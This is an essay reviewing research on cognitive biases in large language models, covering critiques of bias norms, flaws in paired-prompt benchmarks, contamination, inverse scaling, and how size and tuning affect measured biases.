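The argument would be stronger if models followed a norm on problems that don't resemble published ones, or if following it helped them reach an independent goal, such as making accurate forecasts. The argument becomes circular if the answers of larger models determine which norm is correct, because larger models will then count as less biased whatever they answer.

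### Shortcuts that work and thinking that costs

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the best-known critic of research on biases, argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) that researchers are themselves biased toward seeing systematic errors where there is only random error or no verifiable error. He accepts that people make plenty of mistakes, but he doesn't think a rule of statistics is automatically a norm for every situation.

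Gigerenzer also questions where the norms apply. In *The rationality wars* (2024), he points out that Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its modern foundations, meant it for "small worlds", in which a person knows every possible outcome and its consequences. A lottery is a small world, but launching a new product is not. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2012), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, argue that outside small worlds, simple heuristics can match or exceed the accuracy of strategies that use more information and computation.

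A biased rule can give more accurate estimates than an unbiased one when its estimates vary less. Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, while a complicated method has no bias but a standard deviation of 20 because it fits noise in the data. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so it is 100 + 100 = 200 for the simple rule and 0 + 400 = 400 for the complicated method.

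Gigerenzer also argues that many errors depend on how a problem is presented. Suppose a disease has a base rate of 10%, and a test detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Most people can't work out what a positive result means from these percentages. The problem is easier with whole numbers of people. Of every 100 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 90 healthy people, 9 also test positive, so half of those who test positive have the disease. In a study by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001), a two-hour course in this method raised students' correct answers from 10% to 90%, and the rate was the same three months later.

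Gigerenzer adds that there is little evidence that biases do much harm. A review by Arkes and colleagues (2016) covered more than 100 studies of people with circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A). In theory, someone could drain such a person's money through a series of trades, but no study showed this happening. He acknowledges that this lack of evidence does not show that biases are harmless.

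His defence works best for vague decisions in an uncertain world. It is weaker when an estimate of a pelican's weight moves with the number on a slot machine, since no plausible environment makes that number informative. That estimate is still an error, but the habit of taking a mentioned number into account may be a good one, because people usually mention numbers for a reason. Removing the habit altogether might cause more errors than it prevents.

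Another defence, the resource-rational view, holds that people make good use of limited time and computing power. Suppose someone starts from an anchor 40 units from their best possible estimate. Each round of thought halves the remaining gap but takes time and effort equivalent to 3 units of error. The total loss after n rounds is 40/2ⁿ + 3n, or 40, 23, 16, 14 and 14.5 for zero to four rounds. The best policy is to stop after three rounds, with the estimate still 5 units too close to the anchor. If each round's time and effort were equivalent to only 1 unit, it would be best to stop after five rounds, leaving a gap of 1.25 units.

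Gigerenzer distinguishes his own view from this kind of optimisation, which again requires a well-defined problem. But the resource-rational view usefully predicts that a bias caused by limited computation should shrink when a model can use more. A model's user can often buy more computation for very little. If a bias stays the same size when they do, limited computation is a poor explanation for it.

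### How a paired benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built one of the largest for cognitive biases. It has five tests for each combination of 30 biases and 200 management scenarios, or 30,000 tests in total. They gave these tests to 20 models.

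Each test uses two nearly identical prompts, a control and a treatment. In one anchoring test, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media, choosing one of 11 options from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt begins with the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers the two prompts in separate conversations, so it can't make the answers agree, much like the students who saw only one version of a problem.

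This design applies the norm that equivalent problems should get the same answer, so it doesn't need a correct answer to compare against. There is no right budget for the new service, but the added question shouldn't change the choice if it is irrelevant.

Malberg and colleagues wrote the templates themselves and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, fill in most of the details. They checked 300 tests by hand and found that three had flaws that could affect their logic. They reversed the order of the options in a randomly chosen half of the tests, because models sometimes favour an option for its position.

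The simplest way to score such a pair comes from Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, who used 30 of these tests, five for each of six biases:

s = k × (treatment mean − control mean) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, and k is +1 if the human bias would raise the answer and −1 if it would lower it. Kraishan asked for ten answers to each prompt and averaged them. If the average choice on an 11-point scale rises from 6.0 to 7.6, and the human bias would also raise the answer, the score is 1.6/10 = 0.16. A score of 1 means the model's answer moved across the entire scale in the direction of the human bias, and −1 means it moved just as far in the opposite direction.

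Malberg and colleagues' own formula usually divides the difference by the larger of the two answers instead, so the score depends on where on the scale the shift happens. On a 7-point scale, a move from 1 to 3 scores 2/3 = 0.67, while a move from 5 to 7 scores 2/7 = 0.29. Kraishan's formula gives 0.33 for both moves. So the two sets of scores can't be compared directly, even for the same model and test.

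### Whether the paired prompts are really equivalent

Kraishan argues that any consistent shift between the two prompts shows sensitivity to something irrelevant, because both prompts contain the same decision-relevant information. That is debatable for the marketing budget. When a colleague asks whether you plan to spend more than 87%, you might infer that 87% is a realistic figure, which you would have no reason to do if the number came from a slot machine.

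Jhang deals with this problem by testing anchors from irrelevant and informative sources separately. The anchoring index compares estimates after a high and a low anchor:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose the anchors are 60 and 135. If they come from an informative source and the model's estimates are 80 and 120, the index is ln(1.5)/ln(2.25) = 0.5. If they come from an irrelevant source and the estimates are 85 and 92, the index is about 0.1. The difference of 0.4 measures how well the model distinguishes informative anchors from irrelevant ones. A model that can answer correctly without an anchor can reasonably ignore both kinds, so a small difference isn't always a failure.

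Another problem is that the loss aversion test in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark can count a model as loss-averse for correctly choosing the option with the higher average payoff. Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains. The model chooses between a sure gain, say 100, and an even chance of winning some multiple of 100 or losing 100. Malberg and colleagues require the multiple to be above 2 and describe the gamble as the better choice on average. But if the multiple is 2.5, the gamble is worth only (250 − 100)/2 = 75 on average, less than the sure gain. The gamble has the higher average only if the multiple is above 3, so the problem affects multiples between 2 and 3.

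The two prompts in this test differ only in the order of the options. A model scores as loss-averse if it prefers the sure gain both times, and gets a negative score if it takes the gamble both times. Kraishan notes that we would expect a negative score from a model that maximises its average winnings. A negative score on this test therefore doesn't necessarily indicate bias, and a score of zero doesn't indicate good judgment.

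### Scenarios with a built-in wrong answer

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates, used a program to fill in each one 25 ways, and presented each result at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts. They ran 20 of the models at several randomness settings and collected almost 2.9 million responses across all 45. Depending on the model, 17.8% to 57.3% of responses showed bias. Larger models were generally less biased, up to a certain size.

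Most of these scenarios have one or more answers that count as biased, rather than separate control and treatment versions. A program identifies which answer the model gave, and the score is the share of responses that are not biased. The test therefore measures bias only if the "biased" answers are really errors, which is doubtful for some of Knipper and colleagues' own examples.

In one example, you meet an electrician and a therapist but don't know which is which. One is wearing boots and overalls, and the other a shirt and dress pants. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to pick the person in dress clothes as the therapist, because they consider both people equally likely to be the therapist. But that is true only if clothing is unrelated to occupation. Suppose, conservatively, that electricians are twice as likely as therapists to wear overalls, and therapists are twice as likely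 as electricians to wear dress clothes. The odds are even before you see the clothes, and by Bayes' rule, each person's clothes double the odds that the one in dress clothes is the therapist. The odds become 4 to 1, so the answer counted as biased would be right 80% of the time.

Stereotypes about how people in a job dress can be inaccurate, and acting on them can be unfair even when they are accurate on average. But the task in this scenario is to identify the therapist, which is a question of accuracy, not fairness. OpenAI's o4-mini avoided the stereotyped answers more often than any other model in the study. It might be better at judging probabilities, or its training might have discouraged stereotyping. The score is consistent with both explanations.

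Another example is a choice between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, so Knipper and colleagues treat choosing the sure 100 as a sign of excessive fear of losses. Under expected utility theory, however, each extra coin can matter less than the one before, so people don't have to maximise their average winnings.

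A common way to model this is to value total wealth by its logarithm. Someone with 60 coins would have 160 after taking the sure gain. The gamble would leave them with 260 or 10, which they would value the same as a certain total of about 136, so they should take the sure gain. Someone with 1,000 coins would value the gamble the same as a certain total of 1,145, compared with 1,100 from the sure gain, so they should gamble. Under this model, the better choice depends on how many coins the player has, which the scenario doesn't specify.

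A second version of the question would make a better test. It could give the player 200 coins, then offer a choice between handing back 100 and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of keeping everything and a 20% chance of losing 250. The possible final results would be the same as before, either 100 coins for certain or an 80% chance of 200 and a 20% chance of −50. A model that takes the sure option in one version and gambles in the other is reacting to how the choice is described, whatever its attitude to risk.

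Some of Knipper and colleagues' other examples test for a much clearer error. In one, the model must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and an equally qualified one with an 83% success rate. If success means survival, the first surgeon's success rate is 89%, so there is no sensible reason to choose the second. The total score combines items like this with the disputed ones, so a model could improve its score partly by learning to avoid reasonable answers.

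Gutiérrez-Mandingorra, Heras and colleagues, in *Exploring Cognitive Bias Impact, Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, avoid much of this dispute by using 937 yes-or-no questions with known answers, so a wrong answer is definitely an error. They made three further versions of each question, designed to induce different biases, including the bandwagon effect, the tendency to adopt a view because others hold it. They measured the effect by how much accuracy fell compared with the original questions. But the added material always points to the wrong answer, so even a model that sensibly gave some weight to other people's opinions would lose accuracy.

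### Familiar problems and changed wording

Famous problems like the Linda problem appear in many textbooks and websites, and probably in the training data of most language models. A model that has learned the textbook answer can seem unbiased but still make the same error in a less familiar setting. Memorization could also make a model seem more biased than it is, because these texts also describe the wrong answer that most people give.

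Models have learned a lot about psychological tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used questionnaires. The models could accurately recall questions, understand the scoring, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. Most of these questionnaires don't test for reasoning errors, but classic bias problems are at least as well known.

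New scenarios help, which is one reason to use benchmarks like Malberg and colleagues'. But *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a minor variation on a familiar task may still be a form of contamination. A question with a marketing budget in place of the wheel of fortune still looks like an anchoring experiment if it asks whether the amount is more or less than some number. Malberg and colleagues ask developers not to train on their published tests, but later models may have been trained on them anyway. People also have an advantage on problems they already know, which further complicates comparisons between people and models.

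Researchers can check for memorisation by rewording questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on reworded general knowledge questions. Most models became less accurate as the wording moved away from the original. In law and ethics, average accuracy fell by 20 percentage points when the questions referred to their subject only indirectly. Memorisation may explain some of this drop, but indirect questions can also be harder to understand. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know how much the new wording lowers the accuracy of people who have never seen the originals.

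Wording matters for opinions and decisions too. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave models three versions of the trolley problem, a dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. One version asked whether diverting it was morally permissible, one asked the model to decide whether to do so, and one moved the decision to a plane crash. Some models called the action permissible but didn't take it, while others called it impermissible but took it. Only the second is clearly inconsistent, since people needn't do everything they consider permissible. That inconsistency suggests that a model's answer to one wording doesn't reliably predict its answer to another.

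In Knipper and colleagues' study, the effect of adding detail to the prompts varied by bias. For availability bias, where vivid examples make an event seem more likely, the share of unbiased answers rose from 72% with the least detailed prompts to 87% with more detailed ones. For overattribution, which means blaming someone's character when circumstances might explain their behaviour, the share fell from 67% to 52%. Some of the detailed prompts also asked for "objective" or "accurate" answers, which may have served as a hint that a model's first answer could be wrong. A model's bias score therefore depends partly on how the questions are phrased.

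### How few items there really are

Millions of responses can give a false impression of precision. Knipper and colleagues' 2.9 million responses come from only 20 to 40 templates per bias. If one template has a questionable right answer, every response to it has the same problem, and collecting more responses won't fix this systematic error in the test. Malberg and colleagues have 1,000 tests for each bias, but they all follow one basic design, so a mistake like the one in the loss aversion formula can affect them all.

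Kraishan made 12,350 requests to models but counted only five independent observations per bias, because each bias had five items. Suppose the average score over five items is 0.16 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√5 = 0.067, so the average is 2.4 standard errors from zero. With only five items, the usual threshold for statistical significance is 2.8. With fifty items and the same average and spread, the average would be 7.5 standard errors from zero, far above the threshold. Asking the same five items another thousand times would barely change the result, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between items.

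A benchmark with too few items may miss a bias that is still there. To show that a bias has disappeared, the range of plausible values for its size must be narrow and include zero.

### No bias, a reversed bias and plain noise

A model might also overcorrect. For example, it might lower its estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number, perhaps because it has learned to compensate for anchors. The model is still biased, because the irrelevant number affects its answer. Kraishan found a reversal of this kind for framing.

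A benchmark can detect a reversed bias only if its scoring allows for one. Knipper and colleagues' method can't, because it only counts biased answers in the expected direction. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), which adapts some of its scenarios from Malberg and colleagues, gives 1 for a fully biased answer, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for the standard one, so it has no value for a reversed bias either. Newer work such as *CogBias* (2026) tries to reduce biases as well as measure them, which makes overcorrection a practical concern.

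The signed score shows the direction of a shift, but averaging it across items can hide large shifts because opposite signs cancel. The table shows four imaginary models' shifts on four items with 11 options each. A positive shift is in the same direction as the human bias. The last column averages the absolute values of the item scores.

| Model | Shifts on four items | Average signed score | Average absolute score |
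| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased like people | +2, +2, +2, +2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reversed bias | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Inconsistent | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The inconsistent model is indistinguishable from the unbiased one by signed average, and from the two biased ones by absolute average. A benchmark therefore needs to report both averages, and preferably the results for individual items too.

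This happens in Malberg and colleagues' results. For conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little when new evidence arrives, the average signed score across 20 models was only 0.03. Individual models ranged from −0.44 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.60 for Phi-3.5, so the average describes hardly any of them. The models preferred change, so their averages were strongly negative for status quo bias (−0.42) and the disposition effect (−0.69), which in people is the tendency to sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones too long.

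A bias score can also include random error, which Gigerenzer warns against confusing with systematic error. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picks options at random. Its average signed score was 0.00, as expected, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any real model and well above the real models' average of 0.36. Two random choices from seven options differ six times out of seven, and each difference adds to the absolute score. A model could therefore lower its absolute score by becoming more consistent, with no change in its systematic error.

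Even a low absolute score can be misleading. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, had the lowest score, 0.30, but failed to choose an option in a third of the tests. Malberg and colleagues doubt that good reasoning explains its low score.

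## Whether larger and newer models are less biased

The usual argument that scaling will remove bias assumes that models make systematic errors because they are too small, or have trained on too little data, to work out the right answer. It also assumes that training rewards right answers. If both assumptions are true, a larger model trained on more data will come closer to what training rewards, and its bias will shrink.

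Lack of capacity plausibly explains some errors. A small model may repeat the witness's 80% in the cab problem because it can't do the calculation, in which case a larger model could do better. But Hägele and colleagues' division of the bias term implies that a larger model also matches a flawed training target more closely.

### What text prediction rewards

Pre-training rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever text comes next. Suppose a reasoning problem appears many times in the training text, followed by the same wrong answer 60% of the time and by the right answer 40% of the time. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual continuation. A model that gives each answer 50% has an average penalty of 0.69. A model that has learned the human pattern gives the wrong answer 60% and the right answer 40%, which lowers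 the average penalty to 0.67. A model that gives the right answer 99% and the wrong answer 1% has an average penalty of 2.77.

In this example, training moves the model's predictions towards the human error rate and away from the correct answer. If the model then always gives its most probable answer, its accuracy drops from 50% to zero as its predictions improve. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) expect larger models to be better at predicting valid reasoning, but also reasoning mistakes and misinformation.

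The example leaves out the textbooks, corrections and worked solutions that training text also contains. A capable model can learn which kind of text it is continuing. If a prompt looks like the start of a careful solution, the model may produce the right answer even if most people get the problem wrong. Some text, such as the last line of a long multiplication, is also hard to predict without getting the answer right. So a larger model is probably better at reproducing both the mistake and its correction, and the prompt and later training help determine which one appears.

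Text prediction can also bias answers towards common wording. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe their earlier finding that models reversed a list of words more accurately when the result was a likely sequence of words. The likelihood shouldn't affect accuracy, because the procedure is the same either way.

Bayes' rule shows how such an error could arise. Suppose a model is decoding a message, and the coded letters favour a rare word over a common one by 20 to 1. If the common word appears 100 times as often in ordinary text, the combined odds favour the common word by 5 to 1. The common word is a sensible guess about what someone would write, but it is the wrong answer if the message contains the rare word. For a model that reads the code more reliably, so that the letters favour the rare word by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds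 would favour the rare word by 10 to 1. Such errors should therefore decrease as models become more capable, but persist on tasks that are still hard for them.

McCoy and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they retested the effect on o1-preview, an early reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. In one task, the model decoded messages in which each letter had been shifted a fixed number of places through the alphabet. Its accuracy was 92% when the correct output was very likely text and 47% when it was very unlikely. It also did better on likely outputs in three other tasks, though it often outperformed earlier models.

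McCoy and colleagues also compared common tasks with rare variants. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on both. It was 100% accurate at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% accurate with the second letters, though it wrote a much longer chain of thought for the second letters. But when they made a sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was more accurate in alphabetical order than in reverse. This difference apparently didn't show up on the easier test because o1 was already near the maximum score.

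### Tasks on which larger models did worse

McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but no submission met the criteria for the higher prizes. A submitter could make larger models appear to do worse by marking right answers as wrong, so the organizers had people answer a sample of the questions from each winning task. These people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

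In several of the winning tasks, an instruction conflicts with a familiar pattern. In one, the model must write a quote that ends in "heavy", starting from "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder". In another, π is redefined as 462 and the model must give its first digit. Larger models have learned the usual meaning more thoroughly, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that they rely on it more.

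Hindsight Neglect is closer to a bias studied in people, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the prompt first shows examples in which every bet with a positive average payoff won and every bet with a negative one lost. The model must then judge a bet that lost despite a positive average payoff, or won despite a negative one. The examples' correct answers fit the rule "a bet was good if it won" as well as they fit the intended rule.

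The clearest reasoning error was on a task called Modus Tollens. It gives two statements, such as "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog", and asks whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. It does, but people often get such arguments wrong. McKenzie and colleagues found that in most of the model families they tested, small models were right nearly 100% of the time and large ones nearly 0%. They suggest that the larger models had learned the mistake from human text.

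A flaw in the task makes the small models look better than they were. The correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a model could get a perfect score by always saying "Yes". The fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that larger models lost an ability to reason. But their consistent "No" answers were still a systematic error that appeared as model size increased.

Later models reversed many of these trends. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. Accuracy kept falling with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, including Modus Tollens and Hindsight Neglect, it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. McKenzie and colleagues later reported that GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens.

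Wei and colleagues explain the fall and recovery with a "distractor task", an easier task that resembles the real one. Consider the question "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". A small model guesses. A medium-sized model associates beagles with dogs but fails to account for the "not", so it picks "dog" and does worse than guessing. A large model also accounts for the "not" and answers "pigeon". On this account, a systematic error can appear as models improve beyond guessing, and more capacity eventually removes it. Wei and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it directly.

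Recovery was often incomplete. The largest PaLM model was still less accurate on Modus Tollens than the smallest. On the task with the altered quotes, GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model. A prompt sometimes helped more than size did. PaLM models of every size were almost perfect on Modus Tollens after seeing one example with its reasoning written out.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) reported a similar reversal on problems like the bat-and-ball problem. As OpenAI's earlier models grew, they increasingly gave the intuitive wrong answer that people give, but ChatGPT mostly gave the right one. ChatGPT differed from the earlier models in its tuning as well as its underlying network, so these results don't show that size removed the error.

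Researchers have also cited TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions, as evidence for both sides. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which is mainly about cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy, cites it as an example of larger models giving more false answers. Wei and colleagues cite it as a case where accuracy later recovered.

Even among newer models, larger ones sometimes do worse than smaller ones. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which this happens, which make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. Selecting problems this way exaggerates the gap, because larger models will do worse on some problems by chance if enough are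 tested.

### How tuning can teach a bias or reveal one

Training on human preferences could strengthen a bias that most raters share. Suppose raters compare advice to take a sure gain with advice to take a gamble, and 70% of them prefer the sure gain. Developers usually train a separate reward model to predict such choices. In the standard method, it scores the sure gain higher by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If reinforcement learning then runs to its optimum, it multiplies the model's odds of recommending the sure gain by

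e^(0.85/β)

where β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. If the odds start out even and β is 0.25, they become about 30 to 1, so the model recommends the sure gain 97% of the time. A 70% majority among raters has become an almost uniform habit in the model.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared models before and after tuning. One bias they tested was the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure things. Their example offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. A second version multiplies both chances by four, making the $3,000 certain. Under expected utility theory, this change can't reverse the choice, whatever someone's attitude to risk. But people tend to choose the $4,000 option in the first version and the certain $3,000 in the second.

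They also measured belief bias by comparing arguments about real things with arguments about invented ones. The table shows how bias scores changed from the pre-trained model to the tuned one. A score of 1 is the strongest possible bias in the same direction as human bias. For GPT-3, the middle figure is for a version tuned to follow instructions, and the last is for one that also had reinforcement learning from human feedback.

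| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.55 → 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

Every bias in the table became stronger after tuning, although two of the changes (GPT-3's first step on valid arguments and T5's on the certainty effect) were not statistically significant. But a score near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the pre-trained model reasoned well, because a model that ignores the content of a question can't be misled by it. On another set of questions, the original GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) likewise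 found that the order of the material explained some effects that earlier studies had attributed to a preference for common words.

In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on the logic questions increased along with belief bias. GPT-4, however, was more accurate than the last GPT-3 version and showed somewhat less belief bias. It was also less prone to the certainty effect, scoring 0.20 to the earlier model's 0.43 when both first saw an example of the answer format. But it was more susceptible to a decoy, an extra option that nobody should choose but that makes a similar, more expensive option look good. It scored 0.38 for this bias, compared with 0.00 for the earlier model.

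Tuning may have produced these results by teaching the models to be biased, or by teaching them to answer the question, which revealed a bias they had already learned from text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by swapping the tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. With their usual tuning data, the models had opposite biases on some tests. For example, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments. If the tuning data caused this difference, swapping the data should have reversed it.

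Most of the OLMo versions stayed negative and most of the T5 versions stayed positive. Across 32 biases, two models had more similar scores if they shared a pre-trained network than if they shared tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by pre-training and 0.028 when they grouped them by tuning data. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

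Pre-training therefore seems to matter more than instruction data in determining which biases a model has, but a score of 0.104 still indicates a lot of overlap. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so their training text may not explain all of the difference. The experiment also didn't include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which directly rewards correct answers and might change biases more than instruction data does.

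### Better beliefs, more human preferences

If training text and human raters shape biases, scale might reduce some of them and not others. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested this on twelve models, with a large model, a smaller version and an older model from each of four families. They asked each model 16 questions, mostly classics from psychology, 100 times each.

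Ten questions concerned beliefs and covered topics such as the Linda problem, anchoring and overconfidence. The other six concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay. Bini and colleagues classified each answer as rational, human-like or other. "Human-like" meant the most common human answer that broke the norm. For preferences, the norm was expected utility theory.

On belief questions, larger and newer models were generally more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to only two of the ten questions. The newer but smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro for all ten. On preference questions, models became more human-like. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. The four large models compared as follows:

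| Model | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 3 |

Across the four families, the large newer models were 41 percentage points more likely than the older ones to answer belief questions rationally, but 23 points less likely to answer preference questions rationally. Compared with the smaller versions, they were 24 points more likely to answer rationally on belief questions and 33 points less likely on preference questions. The preference figures are imprecise because they come from only six questions.

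Some of the human-like preferences are clearly inconsistent. One question has two cases. In the first, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. In all 100 runs, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the sure option in the first case and gambled in the second. They did so even with both cases in the same prompt, though the prompt told them to treat the cases as completely separate. Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both cases.

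Other human-like answers are less clearly mistakes. All four large models preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds in every run. This preference violates expected utility theory, but some decision theorists consider it reasonable. So when a model's answers to the preference questions become more human-like, its reasoning has not always become worse.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computation help models identify statistical facts. Another possible explanation is that models reproduce what has been published about these problems. Books that discuss the Linda problem usually say which answer is correct, but books about choices between gambles often focus on what people choose. A large model that reproduced both would look rational about beliefs and human about preferences.

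#### Forecasts and investments

A forecasting task gives some evidence against memorisation as the whole explanation for better beliefs. Bini and colleagues showed models graphs of 40 values that they had generated with the rule

next value = ρ × current value + a random shock

where ρ is the persistence of the series. If ρ is 0.2 and the current value is 50, the best forecast of the next value is 10. Someone who acted as if ρ were 0.6 would forecast 30. People tend to make this error and expect the series to be more persistent than it is.

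The smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) made the same error. The larger ones (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) forecast the next value about as well as the rule behind the series allows. They can't have memorised the answers, because Bini and colleagues generated the series themselves. But the larger models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead. When the prompt included the form of the rule, even their one-step forecasts became more biased. In earlier experiments, the same information made no difference to people's forecasts.

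In an investment task, the models looked at 1,000 share price charts and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. People invest more when the eye-catching parts of a chart show good returns. If the norm is that visual appeal shouldn't matter, the larger models were mostly less biased than the smaller ones. In Bini and colleagues' regression results, the smaller models invested less in visually attractive charts, and in five of the six comparisons the total effect was nearer zero for the larger model. For GPT, one measure of the effect moved from −0.0315 to −0.0055. Bini and colleagues report that larger models' investments depended more strongly on visual salience, as human investments do, but these results mostly show a weaker dependence.

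#### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases with instructions. Telling models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility increased the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help further. Adding a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, reduced the share of rational answers by about 29 points compared with the simple instruction. Bini and colleagues attribute this drop to information overload. The summary might also have made the models more likely to repeat the mistakes it described, since they are trained to continue text.

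### Separating size, generation and tuning

Most of the models being compared differ in several ways at once. Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, but OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and GPT-4o came out a year later and scored higher on a standard knowledge test. Their comparison of Claude 2 with Claude 3 Opus is meant to isolate the effect of a newer generation, but Claude 3 Opus is also estimated to be much larger. Only the Llama models allow cleaner comparisons. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have the same number of parameters but were trained on 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), respectively, while Llama 3 8B and 70B differ mainly in size.

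Knipper and colleagues tested eight biases on more models and more sizes, but their best-known number is misleading. They write in their abstract that models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases", and in their conclusion that such models reduce it "by up to 39.5%". No count of cases in their results gives this number. It matches the percentage-point gap between the most biased model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 57.3% biased answers, and the least biased, o4-mini, with 17.8%.

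The correct maximum difference is therefore 39.5 percentage points, but this does not measure the effect of size. The two models come from different companies, OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o4-mini, and o4-mini is a reasoning model. The Qwen2.5 series gives a better estimate because its models come from the same developer and generation. The table shows the percentage of unbiased answers from four of them, where "B" stands for billions of parameters.

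| Bias | 0.5B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | 56.3 | 58.0 | 72.3 | 76.1 |
| Availability | 64.5 | 79.9 | 95.2 | 98.0 |
| Confirmation | 40.3 | 95.1 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| Framing | 29.6 | 35.8 | 60.2 | 55.8 |
| Interpretation | 21.1 | 50.9 | 70.6 | 63.8 |
| Overattribution | 45.9 | 60.3 | 58.2 | 66.9 |
| Prospect theory | 41.0 | 61.7 | 66.4 | 62.6 |
| Representativeness | 42.8 | 47.0 | 40.1 | 40.5 |
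| Average | 42.7 | 61.1 | 69.4 | 69.4 |

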